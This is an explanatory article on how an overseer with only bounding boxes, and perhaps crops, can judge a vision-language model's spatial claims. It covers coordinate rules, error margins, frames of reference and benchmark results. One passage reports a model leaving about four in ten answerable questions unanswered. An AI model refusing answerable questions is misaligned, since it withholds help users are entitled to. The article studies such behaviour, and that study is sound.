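# Checking claims about where objects are from their bounding boxes

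## What does an overseer know who has two boxes and no image?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its answer may include a spatial claim, such as "the mug is on the table", which has a subject (the mug), a relation (on) and a reference object (the table). Many vision-language models also output a bounding box for each object they mention. This is a rectangle defined by four numbers, which give the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges in the image. A box that comes with an object's name, to show where that object is, is called a grounded box. The survey *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models often produce such boxes, although people tend to think of them as input.

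Suppose an overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, must accept or reject the claim "the mug is on the table" without seeing the whole photograph. The overseer has two grounded boxes, one for the mug and one for the table, and sometimes also the parts of the photograph inside them.

The overseer may be a language model without vision. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), a text-only model judges between two vision-language models that disagree about a picture. The overseer may also be a person, if the picture is private. This situation can arise with smart glasses, which carry a camera and often an AI assistant. Contractors in Nairobi who review footage from Meta's glasses may have seen bathroom visits and sexual activity, according to a Swedish newspaper investigation that Fox News described in *Meta smart glasses privacy concerns grow*. Such reviewers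 also check whether the AI's answers were correct. Meta says it filters the data to protect people's privacy. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) counts anything the glasses record about an identifiable person as personal data. A company could respond by giving its reviewers coordinates instead of the image.

No published experiment seems to have tested exactly this overseer, so the evidence must come from close substitutes. The closest is the task of spatial relation prediction. *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations Between Objects?* (Wen, Jayaraman and Gao, 2024) defines it formally. A program receives an image, a relation word, and a box and category name for each of two objects. It outputs 1 if the relation holds and 0 if not. Without the image, the program would be in the overseer's position, except that it would still have to answer yes or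 no.

Strong models make few mistakes on easy questions, but most of those mistakes are errors of visual perception, so their claims about images are worth checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with it than with text. The prompts covered much besides spatial relations, and the seed questions were chosen because at least one model had got each of them wrong.

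*Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani et al., 2025) tested the models of that time on pictures of objects arranged on a table. Rewording a question into a logically equivalent one could be enough to make them do worse. The scoring rubric in *RuCL* (2026), which presents a method for training models on images and text, still lists swapping left and right as a common error. A strong model's spatial claims are probably right, but knowing this does little to help an overseer find the wrong ones.

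### Boxes, crops and overlap

The example throughout is an invented photograph, 1000 pixels wide and 800 high, in which the model has reported four objects.

| Object | Box [left, top, right, bottom] | Width × height | Pixels inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | [450, 235, 600, 700] | 150 × 465 | 69,750 |
| Ball | [650, 610, 710, 670] | 60 × 60 | 3,600 |
| Table | [100, 465, 400, 720] | 300 × 255 | 76,500 |
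| Mug | [230, 462, 252, 488] | 22 × 26 | 572 |

Columns are numbered from the left edge of the picture and rows from the top, so a larger row number means a lower position. The mug's box spans columns 230 to 252 and rows 462 to 488.

Other systems write the same information differently, so the overseer has to know which convention is being used. The models trained in *SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put the left edge first, as in the table above. *Point What You Mean* (2025), on instructions for robots, puts the top edge first and rescales both axes to 0–1000, whatever the size of the picture. The mug's box would then be [578, 230, 610, 252]. An overseer who read the person's numbers in the wrong order would get a rectangle 465 pixels wide and 150 high, and might conclude that the person was lying down.

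A crop is the piece of the image inside one box. A union crop is the piece inside the smallest rectangle that holds both objects. For the person and the ball, that rectangle is [450, 235, 710, 700], which covers about 15% of the photograph.

Researchers measure how well two boxes agree by their intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one of them covers)

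Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. IoU is usually used to compare a model's box for an object with a trusted box for the same object, and the *RuCL* rubric accepts a box only if the IoU is above 0.5. The same shift lowers the IoU much more for a small box than for a large one. Shifting the person's box sideways by 8 pixels still leaves an IoU of 0.90 with the original, but the same shift lowers the mug's to 0.47, which fails. The person's box could be 49 pixels out of place and still pass.

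When one object hides part of another, an annotator can reasonably draw the partly hidden object's box in two ways. A visible box surrounds only the part that shows, while a full-extent box surrounds the whole object. If a bench hid the person's legs from row 600 down, the visible box would end at row 600 and the full-extent box at row 700. The overseer can't tell from the box's four numbers which kind the model has given.

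A visible box is also a poor guide to how much of the object is hidden. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly, dividing the number of the object's pixels that are visible by the number that would be visible without the obstacle. A person behind a slatted fence could have a visible fraction of one half and a visible box exactly as large as the full-extent box.

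### What the coordinates leave out

The photograph has 800,000 pixels. For any one claim the overseer gets eight numbers and two names.

An overseer who has only the two boxes can't tell what shape the objects are. The table's box would fit a solid chest just as well, and it includes the air between the table's legs. The direction things face is also missing, since the person's box is the same from the front and from behind. Where two objects overlap in the picture, a viewer can usually see which one covers the other, but the coordinates don't record this. They also don't show whether the objects touch, because contact is between surfaces and a box has only edges. The *RuCL* rubric treats a cup on a table and a cup hovering above it as different answers, a distinction anyone who could see the cup would make.

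Some of the lost evidence lies outside the objects. Wen and colleagues mention shadows, which can indicate depth and contact, and obstacles, which affect whether one thing is "next to" another. A wall between the person and the ball would not change either box as long as it hid neither of them, and nor would a second table that the model didn't mention.

The objects' names restore some of the missing information, but they can mislead. Mugs are often on tables, and a text-only model has learned this from its training text. Wen and colleagues point out that in earlier collections of labelled relations, the names of the two objects predicted the relation well without any image. But a prediction like this is based on where mugs usually are. The overseer has to judge a claim about a particular mug, and errors are most important to catch when that mug is somewhere unusual.

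Two crops restore much of the information about each object separately. The person's crop would normally show which way the person faces, and the table's crop would show whether it is a table or a chest. The amount of detail depends on the crop's size, and the mug's crop has only 572 pixels. If the image is private, a crop of a person may contain exactly what the reviewer was not supposed to see. The overseer also needs the crops' coordinates to know where the objects were in relation to each other.

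Separate crops of the two objects leave out what lies between them. Columns 600 to 650, the strip between the person's box and the ball's, are in neither crop, and neither is any shadow the ball casts outside its box. The union crop includes the strip. It also seems to hold most of what an automatic system uses. *RelateAnything* (2026) reports tests in which a program for naming relations kept 75% to 92% of its first choices when given only the pixels inside the union box, though an unchanged choice may have been wrong both times. For the mug and the table, the union crop adds almost nothing, because the table's crop already contains all but the top three rows of the mug's box.

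### Supported, contradicted, undetermined

The overseer needs three verdicts. The boxes support a claim if it is true in every arrangement of real objects that a camera could have photographed to give exactly these two boxes. They contradict it if it is true in none of those arrangements, and leave it undetermined if it is true in some and false in others. The claim that the ball is in the lower half of the picture is supported, because the ball's box lies between rows 610 and 670 of 800. The claim that the mug is in the bottom right-hand corner is contradicted. Whether the person is facing the table is undetermined, because the same two rectangles fit a person looking at the table and a person looking away.

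"Undetermined" has to stay separate from "contradicted", because a claim that the evidence fails to establish may still be true. For example, the boxes do not establish whether the person is facing the table. An overseer who calls every unestablished claim false would have to reject both "the person is facing the table" and "the person is not facing the table", although one of them is true. The two verdicts also call for different actions. The overseer can send a contradicted claim back as an error, whereas an undetermined claim is a reason to ask for a crop, a second photograph or somebody who is allowed to look at the first one. If anyone uses the verdicts to train the model, repeatedly marking its true claims as false will also teach it the wrong lesson.

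Some recent tests allow the third verdict. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using (2026)*, a model must say whether one outlined object is left or right of another, or return an empty value if this is not determined. The question also specifies the frame of reference, the viewpoint from which "left" and "right" are judged.

A model that can answer "cannot determine" may not use that option sensibly. Zhang and colleagues hid objects behind furniture in computer-generated rooms, first partly and then completely, and asked eight vision-language models spatial questions. Once the object was completely hidden, "cannot determine" was the right answer to any question that required seeing it. The models gave that answer only slightly more often as the object disappeared, and not consistently. More structured prompts helped on the unanswerable questions but reduced accuracy on the answerable ones.

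Newer models differ widely in how often they decline unanswerable questions. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let models move through scans of real rooms to gather views, and made some questions unanswerable by removing every view of the object concerned. Claude Opus 5.5 declined none of these. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1%, about the same as the human experts, who were given the best views and declined 81.8%. Opus still had the higher overall score, 74.0 to 55.1. Terra also left about four in ten of the answerable questions unanswered, which earns no credit on the benchmark. Some of those refusals may have been justified, since Terra had to find the evidence by itself and may have missed it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the overall score rewards guessing, so they report the rate of correct refusals alongside it.

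All of these models were given images. An AI overseer that has only the eight coordinates of two boxes will get many more questions it should decline, and there is little evidence here that it would decline them unprompted.

Every verdict also assumes that the boxes are right. Sultan and colleagues show a model that correctly placed a lamp to the back right of a girl, although its boxes for both were very inaccurate. An overseer working from those boxes could reason correctly and still reject a true answer.

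In the example scene, the model that saw the photograph makes four claims, and the overseer has the boxes from the table above to judge them by:

- The ball is left of the person.
- The ball is behind the person.
- The mug is on the table.
- The table supports the mug.

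## Which claims can be settled by comparing the coordinates of two boxes?

The ball's box begins at column 650 and the person's box ends at column 600, so the whole ball is to the right of the person in the picture. If "left" means left in the picture, the coordinates contradict the model's claim that the ball is left of the person. But "left" may refer to the person's own left, which is on the right side of the picture if the person is facing the camera.

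Image-plane relations are those that depend only on positions in the flat picture. Coordinates can settle claims about them, but there is more than one way to write the rules.

### Centres and edges

One common rule compares the centres of the two boxes. A box's centre column is halfway between its left and right edges, and its centre row is halfway between top and bottom. A stricter rule compares the edges that face each other.

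| Claim | Rule by centres | Rule by edges |
|---|---|---|
| A is left of B | A's centre column < B's centre column | A's right edge < B's left edge |
| A is right of B | A's centre column > B's centre column | A's left edge > B's right edge |
| A is above B | A's centre row < B's centre row | A's bottom edge < B's top edge |
| A is below B | A's centre row > B's centre row | A's top edge > B's bottom edge |

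Checking a claim about overlap or containment requires all four edges of each box. Two boxes overlap if each begins before the other ends, in both columns and rows. Box A is inside box B if none of A's edges lies beyond the corresponding edge of B.

Any pair that passes the edge rule also passes the centre rule, but a pair can pass the centre rule and fail the edge rule. The mug's centre is at column 241 and the table's is at column 250, so the mug is left of the table by the centre rule. It fails the edge rule because its columns (230 to 252) fall within the table's (100 to 400). Few people would describe a mug in the middle of a table as left of it. The filtering code in *Synthetic Visual Genome* (2025), a collection of labelled relations, compares centres and requires a difference of only one pixel, so it would accept this claim.

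A cautious overseer can apply the edge rule in both directions. The boxes then support the claim that A is left of B if A ends before B begins, contradict it if B ends before A begins, and otherwise leave it undetermined. This settles "left" claims about the ball and the person, and about the table and the person, since the table ends at column 400 and the person begins at column 450. It does not settle whether the ball is below the person, because the ball's rows lie entirely within the person's, even though its centre is lower (row 640 against 467.5).

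The mug's box overlaps the table's but is not quite inside it, because its top edge is three rows too high. Neither fact settles whether the mug is on the table. A mug on a windowsill behind the table could have exactly the same box, so neither "on" nor "behind" is an image-plane relation. *Introduction to the 1st Place Winning Model of OpenImages Relationship Detection Challenge* (Zhang, Shih and colleagues, 2018) treated "on", "under" and "inside of" as purely spatial, meaning that the relative locations of the two objects were enough to tell the relation. That assumption worked well enough to win a competition on ordinary photographs.

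### The 169 arrangements of two rectangles

The order of two intervals' edges can establish exactly thirteen relations between them. Allen (1983) listed these in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* so that programs could reason about events without exact dates. For example, if one event happened during a second, and the second was before a third, then the first was also before the third. A box covers an interval of columns and an interval of rows, so the same relations apply to boxes. In the examples below, Y is the interval of columns that the table covers, 100 to 400.

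| X in relation to Y | Order of the edges | Example of X | Same relation with X and Y swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | X ends before Y begins | 20 to 60 | after |
| meets | X ends exactly where Y begins | 20 to 100 | met by |
| overlaps | X begins first and ends inside Y | 20 to 200 | overlapped by |
| starts | both begin together, X ends first | 100 to 200 | started by |
| during | X begins later and ends earlier | 230 to 252 | contains |
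| finishes | X begins later, both end together | 300 to 400 | finished by |
| equals | both edges coincide | 100 to 400 | equals |

An interval X can be positioned relative to an interval Y in thirteen ways. Each edge of X can be before Y, at its start, inside it, at its end or after it. Since X's first edge can't come after its second, there are fifteen combinations. Two of these are impossible if X has any width, because they put both edges at Y's start or both at its end.

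Two boxes have one of the thirteen relations horizontally and one vertically, and any combination can occur, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 arrangements. *A New Tractable Subclass of the Rectangle Algebra* (Balbiani, Condotta and del Cerro, 1999) sets them out as a system for reasoning about upright rectangles. The rectangles can stand in for objects of any shape. *On Distributive Subalgebras of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (2015) defines the relation between two regions by the smallest upright rectangle around each, and a well-drawn bounding box is such a rectangle. *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* (2023) applies the algebra to the boxes of objects in traffic.

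In the example scene, the ball is "after" the person in columns and "during" the person in rows. The mug is "during" the table in columns and "overlaps" it in rows. Every rule that only compares edges picks out some of the 169 arrangements:

- "A is left of B", by edges, is true in 13 of them: A's columns must be "before" B's, and the rows can have any relation.
- "A overlaps B" is true in 81, since nine of the thirteen relations give two intervals some shared length, and the boxes need this on both axes.
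- "A is inside B" is true in 16, since A's interval must start, finish, equal or be during B's on both axes.

The order of the edges determines the centre rule's answer in 143 of the 169 arrangements. A's centre is left of B's in 65 of these, right of it in another 65, and in the same column in 13. In the other 26 arrangements, one box's columns lie strictly within the other's, and the answer depends on the distances between the boxes' edges. The mug and the table are one of these cases, so the centre rule is also least like ordinary speech here.

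The order of the edges doesn't show how far apart they are. The ball would be "after" the person whether the gap were 500 pixels or one. Eggert (2026), in *PAA*, a version of Allen's system for times that are only roughly known, objects to the original relations because one label can cover very different situations and a tiny shift in one edge can change the label. The seven relations that need two edges to coincide are the most fragile. If edges can take any value and have random errors, an exact tie has probability zero. Pixel coordinates are whole numbers, so ties do occur, but they may be accidents of rounding. Without ties, only six relations remain on each axis, which gives 36 arrangements of two boxes.

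### How large does the gap have to be?

The mug's box is outside the table's by three rows. A model that draws boxes can easily be off by that much, so the overseer needs to know how often an error of a given size would reverse a comparison.

Suppose that every edge has a random error with standard deviation s, and that the errors are independent. A centre is the average of two edges, so the variance of its error is s²/2. Subtracting one centre from another adds their variances, which gives s²/2 + s²/2 = s². The difference between two centres therefore also has standard deviation s. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true gap between the centres is d pixels, then

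chance of getting the order wrong = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Eggert derives the same formula for the order of two uncertain moments. With s = 10 pixels, the chance of the wrong order is about 21% for a true gap of 8 pixels and about 2% for a gap of 20.

The overseer sees the measured gap, not the true one. The formula still works with the measured gap if all true gaps in that range were about equally likely before measurement.

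Comparing two single edges involves more error, because nothing is averaged. The standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4s, or 14 pixels here. The 50 columns between the person and the ball are 3.5 times that, so random error would reverse their order only about once in 5,000 cases. The mug sticks out by only three rows, so random error matters much more. An error of 10 pixels would be very large for an object 22 pixels wide, so suppose the mug's edges have a standard deviation of 2 pixels and the table's have one of 10. If the mug's top edge is truly three rows above the table's, the boxes will show it below 38% of the time.

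The assumption that the edge errors are independent may be a poor one. If a model tends to shift whole boxes sideways, the left and right edges of a box have the same error, and averaging them doesn't reduce it. The chance of getting the order wrong then rises from 21% to 29% for a gap of 8 pixels, and from 2% to 8% for a gap of 20. But if the model shifts every box in the picture by the same amount, the errors cancel and the order is always right.

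The usual remedy is a dead zone, a range of small gaps in which the overseer gives no verdict. With s = 10 and a dead zone of 20 pixels either way, a true gap of 8 pixels leads to a wrong verdict 0.3% of the time, compared with 21% without the dead zone. However, the overseer reaches no verdict in 88% of such cases and the right verdict in about 12%. An overseer who can ask for more evidence will usually accept this, since they can follow up on an abstention but may not notice a false verdict.

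The dead zone must be the same width for every comparison of edges. Eggert shows that the thirteen relations cover every case exactly once only if the tolerance for "these edges coincide" equals the margin for "these edges are apart". If the overseer counted edges up to 10 pixels apart as coinciding and edges at least 20 pixels apart as separate, a gap of 15 pixels would fit none of the relations.

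Dead zones are common. *RelCheck* (2026), a system for correcting false claims about images, uses one. *GenEval* (2023), a test for image generators, chose its minimum distance to match human judgement. Its annotators marked two objects as not offset in either direction when they were very close together. The minimum distance is about a tenth of the size of the boxes, and the rule's agreement with annotators was about 0.82 on images not used for tuning. A difference of 9 pixels between the centres of a mug and a table 300 pixels wide would fall well inside that dead zone.

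### Left in the picture and left in the room

Even perfect boxes can settle only which object is further left in the picture. A floor plan of the room, drawn with the camera at the bottom, can show the two objects in the opposite order.

Suppose that the camera is level, that its axis (the line straight ahead) meets the picture at column 500, and that its focal length is 800 pixels. An object X metres to the right of the axis and Z metres in front of the camera then appears at

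column = 500 + 800 × X/Z

A picture orders objects from left to right by their direction, X/Z, where X is the distance to the right of the camera and Z is the distance away from it, while a plan orders them by X alone. For example, an object 2 metres to the right and 10 metres away appears at column 660, and another 1 metre to the right and 2 metres away appears at column 900. The first object is therefore left of the second in the picture but right of it on the plan.

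If two objects are on opposite sides of the camera's axis, their left-to-right order is the same in the picture and on the plan, however far away they are. Here the axis is at column 500. The table's centre is at column 250 and the person's is at 525, so the table is also left of the person on the plan. The ball and the person are both right of the axis, by 180 and 25 columns. The ball would be left of the person on the plan only if the person were more than 7.2 times as far from the camera as the ball. This reasoning can fail if somebody has cropped the picture, because the axis may no longer be at column 500.

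Mirroring is worse because it reverses left and right everywhere. In *Acquiring Common Sense Spatial Knowledge through Implicit Spatial Templates*, Collell, Van Gool and Moens (2017) point out that a picture keeps its meaning when mirrored but not when turned upside down. When they trained programs to predict where objects would be, they mirrored every picture in which the reference object was left of the subject, so that the reference object was always on the right. Because a mirrored picture keeps its meaning, the overseer can't detect the mistake from the names of the objects. For example, a child can walk a horse from either side, so the reversed boxes look normal.

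"Above" and "below" have a similar problem, because an object that is lower in the picture is not always lower in the room. Two balls on the same flat floor are at the same height, but the more distant one appears higher in the photograph. Collell and colleagues, however, treat "below" as a word that fixes the arrangement, since an object below another must be lower.

For a level camera, the horizon lies along the centre row, here row 400. Anything above that row is higher than the camera, and anything below it is lower. The person's box begins at row 235 and the mug's at row 462, so the top of the person is higher than the top of the mug. If the camera is tilted 15 degrees downwards, the horizon moves up by 800 × tan 15°, or about 214 rows, to row 186. All four boxes in the example are below that row, so their rows alone no longer settle which object is higher. If the camera points straight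 down, the order of the rows gives no information about height.

Sideways tilt matters too, and smart glasses tilt whenever the wearer's head does. Two lamps at the same height and the same distance from the camera, 400 pixels apart, should appear in the same row. If the wearer's head leans by 3 degrees, their rows differ by about 21 pixels, which is outside a dead zone of 20 pixels, so the overseer would report one lamp as above the other.

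### Do the rules agree with people?

Elmaaroufi, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, make the strongest case for box rules. They claim that 2D geometry alone can reliably determine qualitative spatial relations, and used this idea to generate more than 8.5 million questions and answers from driving photographs. A typical question is whether any traffic sign is to the left of any truck. The program answers "Yes" if it finds a sign whose box has its right edge to the left of the left edge of a truck's box, and "No" otherwise.

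The dataset's questions are mostly about horizontal relations. Besides left and right, they ask which object is leftmost or rightmost, which third or grid cell of the picture an object is in, whether objects form a row or a cluster, and which object has the largest box. None asks whether one object is above, below, on or inside another. Some versions of the dataset also ask which object is closer to the camera. Boxes alone were not enough to answer this, so the program uses a depth map estimated from the image.

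Four people checked 317 of the questions and answers from the version without depth and flagged 28 as wrong or confusing, so about 91% passed. The problems included 12 unclear answers, 8 invalid ones and 5 mistakes in the original labels, with some questions flagged more than once. This is good evidence that the method works on street scenes under favourable conditions, with boxes from careful human annotation rather than a model. The sample also included questions about counting and size, so 91% is not the pass rate for left-right questions alone. Each person checked a separately drawn random sample, so most questions probably got only one opinion.

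Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared *GRAID* with a dataset that relies on 3D reconstruction. They had people check 250 questions from that dataset, and 144 of the answers, or 57.6%, were incorrect. But the abstract gives 57.6% as the share that was valid. By the counts, only about 42% were correct, so *GRAID* did even better by comparison than its abstract suggests. However, the other dataset includes questions about distances in centimetres, which are much harder to answer from one photograph than questions about whether a sign is left of a truck.

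*GRAID* also shows that cautious rules leave many questions unasked. Its program asks for the leftmost object only if that object lies fully in the left half of the picture and is separated from the next one by a margin. Only 18.0% of the images that passed the first check for this question yielded a question. The left-of question requires no such margin and always gets an answer. If a sign overlaps a truck by a single column of pixels, that pair counts towards "No", although most of the sign may be to the truck's left. An overseer that could also answer "undetermined" would do so here.

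The main objection to fixed rules is that people don't use "left" and "right" this way. In *Why Settle for Mid*, Rezaei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) had three people judge 2,000 generated images against prompts such as "a cat to the right of a bowl", deliberately giving them no strict definition of a correct relation. Three existing scores that compare box centres matched the human verdict on 73% to 77% of the images. The paper's own score, which uses each object's outline instead of its box, matched it on 88.9%. This score is the probability that a random pixel from the first object is to the right of a random pixel from the second, minus the probability that it is to the left. A result of at least 0.5 counts as "right of".

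Not all of that improvement comes from the better rule, because the scores used different programs to find the objects. People could also mark an object as missing, so some of the disagreements may have been about detection. *FoR-SALE* (2025), a system for correcting the layout of generated images, reports strong agreement with people for geometric rules applied from the camera's viewpoint. Cohen's kappa was 0.791 on 200 images, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But its checker also had estimates of depth and the direction each object faced.

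The overseer has an advantage over a program that must find relations by itself, because the claim already names the relation. *ESPLoRA* (2025), a paper on training image generators, accepts that a common box rule may be good enough for checking a known relation. It considers the rule too ambiguous for extracting relations from pictures, and adds distances between edges.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate their objection with a dog and a spreading tree. Suppose the tree's trunk is at column 600, but its box covers columns 100 to 700 because its branches reach far to the left. A dog under the branches, at columns 450 to 520, is left of the trunk. The dog is right of the tree under the centre rule, because its centre column is 485 and the tree's is 400.

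An overseer without outlines can still compute the new score by treating each box as solid. For the dog and the tree, the score is 0.28, too low to count as "right of". For the mug and the table, the score for "left of" is 0.06, which also agrees with ordinary speech. But if the trunk were at column 650 and the dog at columns 580 to 640, the score would be 0.70. The dog would then count as right of the tree while standing to the left of its trunk, and the overseer would need the tree's crop to see this.

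## Whose left is meant, and can the boxes show it?

The model's claim that the ball is left of the person is false if "left" means left in the picture, but it may be true if "left" means the person's own left. The overseer can't judge the claim without knowing which frame of reference the model used.

The linguist Stephen Levinson identified three main types of frame of reference, as Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* A viewer-centred frame uses the viewpoint of somebody looking at the scene, usually the photographer but sometimes a listener who stands elsewhere. An object-centred frame uses the reference object's own front, so a car's left side stays the same when the viewer walks round it. An environment-centred frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south.

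Boxes suit the viewer-centred frame best, because the camera is the viewer and the image columns run from its left to its right. For an environment-centred claim, the overseer also needs the camera's heading. The ball, which is to the right of the person in the picture, was further north than the person if the camera faced west and further south if it faced east.

Lee and colleagues also describe a psychological theory of how people apply a frame. To decide whether a ball is left of a car, people centre a "spatial template" on the car, turn it to match the frame, and check whether the ball falls in the region they accept as "left". The size of this region varies between people and situations. The boxes show roughly where to centre the template, but not which way to turn it if the frame is the car's own.

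### Where is the front of a tree?

A tree has no front of its own, so people who say that a dog is in front of a tree have to give it one. In a viewer-centred frame, they can do this in two ways. They can treat the tree as facing the viewer, like a partner in conversation, which makes the near side its front, or as facing the same way as the viewer, like the person ahead in a queue, which makes the far side its front.

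Languages differ in which convention their speakers prefer, and the choice can affect "left" as well as "front".

| Convention | Example | Front of the tree | Left of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated: the tree shares the viewer's direction | Hausa | Far side | Left in the picture |
| Rotated: the tree faces the viewer, as another person would | Tamil | Near side | Right in the picture |
| Reflected: the tree faces the viewer but keeps the viewer's left and right | English | Near side | Left in the picture |

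"The dog is behind the tree" therefore puts the dog further away in English, but nearer by the usual Hausa convention. An overseer would have to reverse the coordinate rule for "left" under the Tamil convention. These conventions are preferences, not strict rules. Hausa also permits the English reading, although less usually, and it may confuse people.

### The person's own left

Unlike a tree, a person has a front, so "left of the person" can also be object-centred. In that reading, whether the model's claim is correct depends on which way the person faces.

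| Meaning of "left of the person" | Which way the person faces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the picture | Any way | Contradicted |
| The person's own left | Towards the camera | Supported |
| The person's own left | Away from the camera | Contradicted |
| The person's own left | Towards one side of the picture | Undetermined |
| The person's own left | Unknown | Undetermined |

The verdicts for the person's own left assume that the ball was further right in the room as well as in the picture. This assumption is safe unless the person was many times further from the camera than the ball.

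The side-on case is undetermined because it depends on depth. Suppose that the ball is x metres further right than the person and z metres further from the camera, with z negative if the ball is nearer. Suppose also that the person starts by facing the camera and turns towards the right of the picture by an angle α. If everything on the person's left-hand side counts as "left", the ball is left of the person when

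x cos α + z sin α > 0

When the person faces the camera, α is 0 and only x matters. At 180 degrees the person faces away and the sign of x reverses. At 90 degrees only the depth, z, matters, which the two boxes do not directly record. At 45 degrees, a ball 1 metre to the right is on the person's left unless it is more than 1 metre nearer the camera than the person is.

A rough idea of the facing direction is often enough. If the ball and the person are no farther apart in depth than they are sideways, the ball stays on the person's left as long as the person is turned less than 45 degrees from facing the camera. But mistaking the person's back for their front reverses the answer.

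A crop of the person will usually prevent that mistake, since it shows either a face or the back of a head. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used crops to build *ViewSpatial-Bench*, a test of how well models adopt other viewpoints. Their program cut out each person along the box, divided the crop at the shoulders, and used another model to estimate which way the head and the body were turned. They left out people whose gaze differed greatly from the direction of their head, and labelled complex cases by hand.

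A person looking over their shoulder is also ambiguous, because the crop may clearly show where the face and torso point but not which one defines "front". Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020) came across this ambiguity in *Rel3D*, a collection of spatial relations in computer-generated scenes, with a radio "in front of" a man whose face and torso pointed in different directions.

Automatic estimates of facing direction are still imprecise. In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark an object's front, left and up directions on a picture. On 7,273 views of people, their best version got all three directions within 30 degrees 70% of the time, compared with 45% for an existing specialist program. These models saw whole images instead of crops. The test may also understate how well they can tell a front from a back, because it measures angles in the flat picture, where an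 arrow pointing almost straight at the camera is very short and a small error can change its angle a lot.

If privacy rules out a crop, the model could give the facing direction in words, but that would be another claim from the same model the overseer is trying to check.

Swapping the two objects is sometimes easier. A ball has no front, so "the person is right of the ball" has no object-centred reading. If the viewer is the camera and the claim is in English, the boxes are enough to contradict it, without a crop. An overseer who can question the model could therefore ask where the person is in relation to the ball.

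### Which frame do people choose?

Speakers seldom say which frame they mean, so it would help the overseer if speakers chose one predictably. Goyal and colleagues collected the most direct evidence on this while building their dataset. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, arrange two objects in a virtual room to match a statement such as "person to the left of car". The instructions did not mention frames.

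Afterwards each worker saw the finished scene from another viewpoint and said whether the statement still held. Those who said yes had used the car's own left, which doesn't change when the viewer moves, and the rest had used the viewer's left.

Workers used both frames, and their choice depended on the object and the relation. Objects that often got an object-centred reading for "left of" tended to get one for "right of" too (r = 0.79, or about 62% shared variation). The link between "in front of" and "behind" was much weaker (r = 0.4, or 16%). For a camera, workers' choices differed greatly between "in front of" and "behind". Goyal and colleagues suggest that how people use an object may influence the frame they choose.

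The weaker correlation may be partly noise, because some percentages could be based on as few as 11 scenes. The workers were also building scenes, which is a slightly different task from describing a photograph. Still, the results give little support to a simple rule such as "people always use a car's own left". An overseer who guessed the frame from the object's name would sometimes be wrong.

Goyal and colleagues plotted where the objects in the finished scenes stood relative to the viewer. When workers had used the viewer's left, a fairly clean boundary separated the true cases from the false ones. When they had used the object's left, there was no such boundary, because the reference object could be facing any way. Checking a claim about the object's left therefore requires knowing which way the reference object faces, even when the objects' exact positions in the room are known.

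### Which frame do models use?

The claims that the overseer checks come from a model, so the model's habits matter more than people's. Lee and colleagues studied these habits in 2024 with COMFORT, a test that uses computer-generated images. In one set of images, a ball moved around another ball in steps of 10 degrees. In the other set, a basketball moved around one of ten things with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a sofa, while a bystander stood in the scene. The researchers asked the models whether the moving ball was left of, right of, in front of or behind the other object. Some questions named no viewpoint, and others specified the camera's, the bystander's or the object's.

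Six of the nine models behaved like English speakers. Without instructions, they used the camera's left and right and treated the near side of a ball as its front. The other three showed no clear preference. Models did badly when the question named a viewpoint other than the camera's. On the scenes with objects that have a front, GPT-4o was correct 78.3% of the time from the camera's viewpoint but averaged about 51% from the other two viewpoints, where guessing would give 50%.

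Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4o the questions in 109 languages. It followed the English convention in Tamil and Hausa, although speakers of those languages prefer other conventions. The researchers machine-translated the questions, so some wording may have been unnatural. But the result suggests that an overseer who reads a model's claim in Tamil shouldn't assume that the model uses "left" as a Tamil speaker would.

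Later tests found the same preference for the camera's view. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models had to work out how a string of characters would look to somebody sitting opposite. Most of the 103 models scored below chance, and about three-quarters of their errors reproduced what the camera saw. An overseer can look for this error. If a model says an object is on the person's own left, but the person's crop shows a face and the boxes put the object on the left of the picture, the model has probably given the camera's left instead.

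Models have improved considerably since the first tests. When *ViewSpatial-Bench* appeared in 2025, GPT-4o scored 35.0% across its five tasks, little better than the 26.3% expected from guessing. By September 2026, Xiao and colleagues had found that GPT-5.6 Terra scored 77.2% on the task that asks where things are from the viewpoint of a person in the picture, but only 45.1% on the task that asks which way the person is looking.

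The camera's view is still much easier for models than anybody else's. Xiao and colleagues also ran the perspective-taking questions from a test called OmniSpatial, with the following percentages correct:

| Model | Camera's viewpoint | Viewpoint of something in the scene | Imagined viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4 | 55.9 | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.3 | 48.1 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 |
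| LeRF-9B | 74.3 | 54.0 | 55.7 |

Xiao and colleagues trained LeRF-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, to draw the reference object's axes on the picture before answering. After training, the model was better at handling viewpoints other than the camera's but worse at handling the camera's own. The drawn axes seem to account for only part of the gain. When Xiao and colleagues turned them by 90 degrees, the model's overall accuracy fell only from 58.0% to 54.1%.

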